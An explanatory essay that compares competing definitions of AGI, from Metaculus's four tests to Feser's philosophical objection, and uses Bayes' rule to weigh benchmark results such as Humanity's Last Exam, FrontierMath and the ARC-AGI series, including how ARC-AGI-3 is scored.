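A forecasting question needs a precise definition, because somebody eventually has to decide who was right. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. "Weak" means only that the bar is fairly low, and has nothing to do with the philosophers' term "strong AI". An older wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system to do all of the following:

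- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, at the standard of a competition called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten past exams in its training data;
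- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its SAT answers or name the objects in the game. This stops a developer from qualifying by bundling four specialist programs together.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. His count combined results from three models, with GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. The question requires one system to pass all four tests, though newer models could probably pass those three. The question was still open in July, when the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027. The median for a companion question that omits the word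 "weakly" was November 2030.

The four tests make the definition precise, but they are an odd sample of human abilities. A model that writes good software and proves theorems does not count as a weak AGI until someone shows that it can get through an old video game. "Emerging AGI" and "weak AGI" sound like much the same thing, yet ChatGPT's makers could have claimed the first label in 2023, and three years later no system had officially earned the second.

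### The case that AGI is already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue by analogy with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards and had very little memory, but people still regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals as the first AGI, despite their flaws.

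Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find generality in the range of topics, tasks, languages and types of input that the models of 2023 could handle, and above all in their ability to attempt new tasks that a user describes. A narrow system does only what its engineers planned for, however many tasks that includes. DeepMind's Gato, with its 604 tasks, was still mostly narrow by that standard. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. But they think that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a separate project.

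Morris and colleagues replied that generality is not enough, because a model that can attempt mathematics but is often wrong does not yet perform well enough. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) put the article in a long tradition of premature announcements. He cites, for example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve.

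The objection about performance has weakened as models have improved. In February 2026 a programmer argued in a forum post, *AGI is Here*, that the newest models met the standard he would have set in 2018. He said they could reason about new problems, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most things a person can do. They could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed that on the software and robotics around them. He called such models "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the name.

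The same month, *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, which reached a similar conclusion. They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In one experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human. The second tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argue that current models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third should not be required for general intelligence because very few people reach it. They add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

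That comparison is less fair than it looks. If a stranger solves an olympiad problem, our experience of other people lets us assume a lot else about them, for instance that they will remember it next week. That experience doesn't justify the same assumptions about a language model. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues more generally that what we know about how a machine was built should affect what we infer from its behavior. He compares this to a shopper who can identify fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that somebody has been stocking the shelves with imitations.

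Maudlin also argues that behavior cannot define intelligence. In principle, a lookup table could hold a good reply to every possible conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. This is an objection to defining intelligence by behavior, but it does not show that current models resemble the table. Tests with new problems are useful partly because a developer cannot store answers to questions that nobody has thought of yet.

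Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the article's standard shifts. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do. When critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement as biased toward humans. They may be right to exclude these tasks, but then their definition needs to exclude them from the start.

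### Feser's objection

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that the definition Chen and colleagues use is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that take intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because it would include a machine that only imitated intelligence, just as defining gold as "a yellow metal" would include pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He thinks computers cannot do this, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. In his view, just as better tricks bring a stage magician no closer to real magic, better programs only produce better imitations of intelligence.

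The complaint about circularity is fair. The argument from how computers work is less convincing on its own, because brain cells also respond to physical signals rather than meanings. A reader of Feser's blog asked how people come to understand words, since their contact with words is physical too. Feser can answer that the human intellect is not purely physical. But his case against intelligent machines then depends on that view, and readers who don't share it have little reason to accept his conclusion. No test score could change Feser's mind about this.

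### Disagreements about words and about facts

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig disagree with Morris and colleagues about how reliable a system must be to be called AGI. Without that term, both groups would say nearly the same thing about the models of 2023, which is that they could try almost any task a user could put into words but often got it wrong.

Some replies to *AGI is Here* disagree about what the term means, and others about what the models can do. One commenter thought it a waste of time to debate whether AGI had arrived, because the term covers so many different things. Another wanted a strict rule that an AI is narrow if there is any computer task that a typical person can do and it cannot. These two could agree about every test result and still disagree about the term. A third commenter expected the new models to do badly outside programming and mathematics, as their predecessors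 had. Trying the models on other work would show whether that prediction was right.

Feser's disagreement with Chen and colleagues does not fit either description. Both sides want to know whether these systems are really intelligent, so they are not just using a word differently, and no experiment would settle the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* comment, argues that the question itself is flawed because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. The post also objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were interchangeable.

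Even a purely verbal disagreement over "AGI" matters when people have agreed to do something once the term applies. A commenter on *AGI is Here* passed on the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers climbing into a cloud. Exactly where the cloud begins makes little difference, except that at some point the hikers need to rope themselves together.

### September 2026

Brockman announced an "AGI era" and said in an interview about Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted the words "AGI has arrived". Both men had products to sell. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The definition matters because Astra might well meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard and still fall far short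 of the one in OpenAI's own charter.

Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, had already defined AGI in August 2025 as software that can pursue goals on its own across different domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester found that Astra clearly built tools, because it wrote its own Python libraries while playing unfamiliar games. Astra also learned, but forgot everything when the session ended. Collaboration was the weakest of the three abilities. Forrester concluded that AGI is here but "just barely competent".

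This verdict is more lenient than it sounds, because Forrester describes its first stage, "competent AGI", as effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. That is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition, in which AGI acts autonomously across domains. It is also a much lower standard than Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

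The most systematic response came on 10 September from the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) assesses Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's. None of the tests is generally accepted, and nobody had tried Astra on some of them. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot account for, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Astra's available scores ranged from near-perfect on FrontierMath to 41.4% on AutomationBench.

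In 2023, Bubeck suggested that a model could remove all doubt by proving theorems that humans did not know how to prove. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced such a result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Combining the achievements of several systems makes AI as a whole look more general than any one of them.

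### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, the two would take success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others take professional skill, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. But the list also includes producing Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries.

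Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this objection, since a system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would score seven, one short of the required eight, and hardly any human could score eight. Forrester adds that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

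The objection works against anyone who treats a score below eight as proof that a system is not AGI, but not against the rule as the AGI Society describes it. Passing a test can be good evidence that a system is AGI even if failing it is only weak evidence that the system is not. For example, someone who wins a Nobel Prize in physics certainly understands physics, but most people who understand physics never win one.

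### GPT-6 Astra under each label

| Label | What it requires | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The level of an unskilled person on most non-physical tasks | Almost certainly |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The level of the median skilled adult on most of those tasks | Unproven |
| Weak AGI (Metaculus) | All four set tests, passed by one system | Unproven |
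| AGI (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Competence at a very wide range of tasks, including unplanned ones | Yes, as did the models of 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Forrester) | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | Yes |
| AGI (Marcus and Brundage) | Eight of ten tasks, as strong evidence | Unproven |
| Real intelligence (Feser) | Abstract concepts and logical reasoning, with a grasp of meaning | No, and no computer could |

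Most of these verdicts are compatible. Astra can be an Emerging AGI, and an AGI in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense, while its status as a weak AGI is still undecided. The two rows for "Competent AGI" appear to conflict only because Forrester uses the term for a different standard than Morris and colleagues do. Feser could accept every other row as a description of what Astra does, provided nobody took it to mean that Astra thinks. He does disagree with Chen and colleagues, who would say that Astra is intelligent.

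Evidence could settle one dispute, whether Astra is a Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid. Testers would have to compare Astra with ordinary skilled people on each kind of task in a broad sample of non-physical work, from teaching a class to settling an insurance claim. Morris and colleagues called for roughly this type of benchmark in 2023 and wanted testers to keep adding tasks, because no list can cover everything a general intelligence could do.

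## The argument that better reasoning scores show progress toward AGI

People who see a record score on a reasoning test and conclude that AGI is getting closer rarely spell out the steps in between. A careful supporter could put the argument like this:

1. Scores on reasoning tests have risen sharply. This has happened on many tests, including new ones that researchers wrote because models had mastered the old ones.
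2. The higher scores mostly reflect better reasoning, and not leaked answers, practice on similar questions or extra computation.
3. Systems that reason better usually get better at other kinds of mental work too.
4. A system with more of the abilities that make up general intelligence is a step toward a system with all of them.

If all four premises are true, rising scores are evidence of progress toward AGI. A supporter of this argument does not have to believe that any current system is AGI, or that reasoning is the whole of intelligence.

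An argument can be weak even if each of its four premises is plausible. Someone who is certain of premise 1 and 80% sure of each of the others, and who treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is the chance that this argument gives a good reason to think AGI is getting closer. Even if the argument fails, AGI could be getting closer for reasons unrelated to test scores.

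A practical version of the argument needs neither premise 3 nor premise 4. A company planning its hiring wants to know what work AI will do and by when, and may not care whether a model is generally intelligent. For that purpose, it is enough if models with higher scores have also done more real work and the trend continues, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. However, AI companies profit from higher scores, and a score may stop predicting useful work once they train for the score itself.

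### How far scores have risen

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. The table gives early and recent results on three well-known tests.

| Test | Early result | Recent result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (o1, January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | About 90% for experts in their own fields |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Experts can need weeks for one problem |
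| International Mathematical Olympiad | 4 of 6 problems (Google, July 2024) | 42 of 42 points (Huawei and Xiaohongshu, July 2026) | 7 of 666 contestants got full marks in 2026 |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, ranging from mathematics to the translation of ancient Palmyrene inscriptions, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the exam because models were scoring over 90% on older ones. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they rejected any question that leading models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which only about 13,000 stumped the models, and reviewers cut those to 2,500, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). OpenAI's o1 answered about 8% of the final questions correctly. It could presumably have answered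 a much larger share of all the questions that experts submitted.

The filter explains why scores started low but not why they rose, because later models had to answer the kind of question that had stumped the earlier ones. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports a best score of 41.0% in its comparison. Eleven months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2%, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Fable could use tools, which the models of early 2025 could not, so tools account for some of the gain.

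FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025 most leading models scored zero on it, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 unpublished problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the rest. With so few problems the difference is not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that OpenAI's access produced the score.

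The test also changed during this period. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could work through per problem tenfold in November 2025, because models kept hitting it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the original set, correcting 12 of the 50 problems and dropping 7. A model that solves a problem correctly loses points if the answer key is wrong, so some scores would have risen on the new version even without better models. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% and Astra's 97.6% are therefore not directly comparable. But models also differ on the new version, on which OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that remain unpublished.

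It is harder to prepare unfairly for the olympiad because the organizers set new problems every year. In 2024, Google's system took two to three days to solve four problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points in 2025. In 2026, two Chinese companies announced full marks.

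Premise 1 still holds after all these allowances, at least for mathematics and academic questions with short answers. Test-makers now struggle to find hard problems with known answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. AI systems have already solved other open problems, many of which appear in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

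### When passing a test is evidence

How much a score should change anyone's mind depends on what other kinds of system could have earned it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes this exact:

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) / [P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)]

Here G means that a system is generally intelligent, and the vertical bar means "given". P(G) is the prior, the probability before the test.

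Suppose the prior probability that a system is generally intelligent is 20%, and that a generally intelligent system would certainly pass the test. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are generally intelligent, and all 200 pass. If 90% of the other 800 also pass, there are 920 passes in total, so passing raises the probability only from 20% to about 22%. If only 10% of the others pass, there are 280 passes, and passing raises the probability to about 71%. The questions could look equally difficult in both cases.

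Google's and OpenAI's models achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an impressive result that gave little information about whether AI had improved at mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes this to bad luck in the difficulty of the problems. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A model with no new mathematical ability would therefore have had a good chance of winning gold too.

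Nobody knows what share of systems without general intelligence could pass a given test. People estimate it from what the task seems to require, and their estimates have often been too low, as they were for checkers and chess. When an obviously limited system passes a test, it makes sense to raise the estimate for similar tests and treat the next pass as weaker evidence of general intelligence.

### What a second test adds

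Models now do well on many tests, which should be stronger evidence than doing well on one. How much stronger depends on whether the same systems pass each test. Of the 280 systems that passed the stricter test, 80 are not generally intelligent. If a second test overlaps with it completely, those 80 pass again, and the probability that a passing system is generally intelligent stays at 71%. If the second test is independent, only 10% of the 80 pass, which leaves 8 alongside the 200 generally intelligent systems and raises the probability to about 96%. If half of the 80 pass, it rises to 83%.

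Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). HLE-Diamond is a refined version of the same exam, so the second lead adds little evidence. FrontierMath overlaps less with the exam, and the two can rank models differently. In September, Astra beat the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, by 97.6% to 87.8%, but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam, by 57.2% to 65.0%. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering on Epoch AI's combined indexes. Good results in both fields are therefore better evidence of progress toward AGI than two good results in mathematics.

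Two tests can also overlap because a developer has prepared for both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, nearly four times the previous record, but Anthropic developed it after the format of those games had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and its gain over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of that genre, though the results can't show what training data Anthropic used. A result on a test that developers couldn't practice for may therefore be as informative as several results on tests they all know.

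### Failing a test and passing it

A common opinion about the ARC-AGI puzzles is that failing them shows a system is not AGI, while passing them shows nothing. The same reasoning seems natural for hangman, since a model that can't play it is surely not AGI, but nobody would call a model AGI just because it can.

This opinion is nearly right, but passing a test must raise the probability at least a little. The probability before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example where 90% of the other systems pass, there is a 92% chance of a pass, which raises the probability only slightly, from 20% to 21.7%, and an 8% chance of a failure, which lowers it to zero. The weighted average is 20%, the same as before the test. If failing lowered the probability and passing left it unchanged, the average would be below 20%.

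The size of the asymmetry depends on the test. All the rows below start from the same 20%.

| Generally intelligent systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 71% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

ARC puzzles belong near the top of the table, because ordinary people can solve them. Humanity's Last Exam and the olympiad are more like the row with 20% and 2%. Nearly everybody would fail them, as with the prize-level tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, so a pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Passing is uninformative only in the last row, where failing is uninformative too.

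François Chollet treated the score of OpenAI's o3 on his original ARC-AGI test as evidence of progress toward AGI, but not as proof of AGI. Jones (2025), in *How should we test AI for human-level intelligence?*, quotes him calling the score "a genuine breakthrough" and crediting the model with substantial power to generalize, while denying that a high score means AGI. Similarly, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) says that high accuracy on the exam "would not alone suggest" AGI, which leaves room for it to count as evidence alongside other results.

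Failures also need careful interpretation, since a capable system can make occasional mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across a family of four related questions, the average fell to 85.8%.

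That drop is less damning than it looks, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. A person who answered 544 easy questions would probably get some wrong too. One silly mistake is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence, but repeated mistakes on the same kind of question are much stronger evidence. The mistakes in this test did cluster, and 73% of them involved visual perception.

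### Whether a system is AGI and whether the field is closer

The calculations so far have concerned whether one particular system is generally intelligent, while the four premises concern whether the field is getting closer to building one. A score can be informative about the second question even if it is useless for the first. Hardly anybody thought o4-mini was an AGI when it led FrontierMath Tier 4 with 6.3%, or GPT-5.2 Pro when it scored 31%. If the prior probability that GPT-5.2 Pro was an AGI had been one in a thousand, even a pass on the stricter imaginary test would have raised it only to about 1%. But the rise from 6.3% to 31% in six months was good evidence that AI was getting better at research-level mathematics.

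Models may be improving broadly, or they may be improving mainly at the kinds of problem that tests contain. Both hypotheses predict a steep rise in mathematics scores, because developers train their models heavily on problems with checkable answers. By Bayes' rule, such a rise is therefore weak evidence for either hypothesis over the other. Improvement on tasks that nobody trained for would be stronger evidence of broad progress, because it would be much less likely if models were improving mainly at test problems.

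Whether a gain in mathematics is progress toward AGI depends on how AGI is defined. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, although GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses more computation, scored only 13% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The rise from 13% to Astra's 97.6% therefore adds nothing to a model's mathematics score under that definition. Under OpenAI's charter, the rise matters to the extent that it lets AI take over valuable work. Under ARC Prize's definition, it matters only if the models learned the mathematics about as efficiently as a person would.

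## The ARC-AGI tests and how they were passed

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He published the first version in 2019. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the tests and runs a yearly competition. ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of the same learning efficiency. AI systems took five years to do well on the first version, a little over a year on the second and less than six months on the third.

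### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet gives a formula for this skill-acquisition efficiency. The full version averages over many tasks and over the different courses of training a system might have had for each one. For a single task and a single course of training, it comes to roughly

intelligence ≈ (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

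Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practiced, and is zero if the simplest method that works during practice also works on the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines priors as what the system knows about the task beforehand, including anything its developer built in, and experience as the amount of new, relevant information it takes in while learning.

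Suppose two systems learn a card game with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 0.9, but the first needs 0.1 units of experience and the second 0.7. The first system's intelligence on this task is 0.45 / 0.3 = 1.5, and the second's is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, because it measures only skill.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defined them using the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task, and there is no general method for finding that program. The ARC-AGI tests instead try to hold most of the formula constant. Every puzzle is new, test-takers see only a few examples, and the puzzles require only knowledge that small children have. If these controls work, differences in skill should reflect differences in intelligence. The priors are the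 hardest part to control, because a company can train its model on any number of similar puzzles beforehand. The formula also leaves out computation, so spending an hour on three examples does not count against a system.

### How a grid puzzle works

The first two versions consist of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new grid and must apply the rule to it. One possible rule, mentioned in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure.

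Suppose the first pair starts with a seven-cell blue shape on the left and a three-cell red shape on the right, and only the blue one remains. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the left one or the larger one. In the second pair, a nine-cell green shape on the right remains and a four-cell blue one on the left disappears. That rules out color and position, but the larger shape was also the taller one both times. In the third pair, a tall, thin shape disappears and a low, wide one with more cells remains, so the rule must concern the number of cells. The test-taker has two attempts to fill in the answer grid, and every cell has to be right.

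Most people see the shapes immediately, but a language model usually receives rows of digits, each standing for a color, and has to work out which digits belong together. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the rule from one doesn't help with the next.

### ARC-AGI-1 and OpenAI's o3

Chollet intended the first version to resist memorization, which had helped AI do well on other tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

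Computers did far worse. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), pointed out that language models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although developers had made them far larger in between. In the 2024 competition, a specialized system reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

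In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that it scored 87.5% when OpenAI used about 172 times as much computation. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) notes that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI did not disclose the price of the other setting. If the price rose in proportion to the computation, each puzzle cost nearly $2,900.

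Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which are provided for that purpose, but this meant the model had already been trained on the test's format. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested.

A later result makes a high score on ARC-AGI-1 look less impressive. In September 2026 Cognizant reported that a network with 75 million parameters, very small by current standards, had solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. The researchers trained it from scratch on ARC data, and training and testing took about four hours in total on one graphics processor. They designed the network around the grids, and it can do nothing except grid puzzles. Its score is not directly comparable with o3's, which came from unpublished puzzles, but it shows that a system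 without general intelligence can do well on this kind of test. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(pass | not G) is higher than it seemed in 2024. A high score is still more impressive from o3, because OpenAI built it to reason about many subjects.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. It kept the format but removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute-force search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes how the new version also focused on what reasoning models found difficult. Models could usually find a single rule but struggled when several rules applied at once and affected one another. They also had trouble treating patterns as symbols. If a small pattern in one corner of a grid is a key to how the other shapes should be colored, a model might check it for symmetry and never use it as a key.

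ARC Prize tested 1,417 candidate puzzles on 400 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. It therefore says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but the average score in the human panel was 60%, according to eWeek.

In December 2024, Chollet had warned that the new version might reduce o3's score to under 30%, while a smart person would still score over 95%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. Both estimates were too high. The o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%, and no leading model had passed 5% by May 2025.

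Late that year Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with software that made the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. Specialized systems caught up a few months later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the competition, whose results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, got 91.25% on the fully private puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. The winning systems run offline, so no AI company saw the puzzles during testing.

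Better reasoning is only part of the explanation. Chollet and colleagues believe that the leading models had also learned a lot about ARC puzzles in training. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as bare numbers, in a prompt that did not mention ARC or say which colors the numbers stood for. The model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is correct for ARC. A developer could go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. New private puzzles would then resemble ones the model had already practiced. In an interview quoted by a poster in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet calls this "preemptive brute forcing".

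The color codes show that Gemini had seen ARC material, but they don't show that Google had trained it this way. People discuss ARC puzzles and share code for them online, so a model could pick up the color codes from ordinary web text. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its games without instructions

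The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen. The player therefore has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it. The earlier versions mainly tested the ability to form a theory of how a puzzle worked.

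ARC Prize also tried to make practice less useful. It published only 25 of the games and made the other 110 harder and deliberately different. Its designers wanted every game to be unlike the others, and the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how they tested for this. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of a separate program for each, the games were probably too similar.

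The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level,

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level on their first attempt. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalize trial and error. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, which costs it little, because it could have earned at most 4% for the level by then. (The equation allows a maximum of 132% for an exceptionally efficient level, although the text of the technical report gives the maximum as 115%.)

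Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

S is zero for any level the player doesn't complete. The first term stops a player from making up for unfinished later levels by doing very well on early ones. The final score is the average of E over all the games.

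Suppose a model finishes three of a game's five levels and takes twice as many actions as people do. Its game score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. If it finished all five levels at the same pace, it would score only 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a model completes few levels, takes more actions than people do, or both.

### What the human baseline means

For the human baseline, ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test center in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level.

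In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games are harder. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary person solves nearly all of them, as some accounts have assumed.

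A typical person would score well below 100% under the rules for AI, because an unfinished level earns nothing. The baseline action count comes only from people who completed the level, so a model that matches it is as efficient as a typical successful player.

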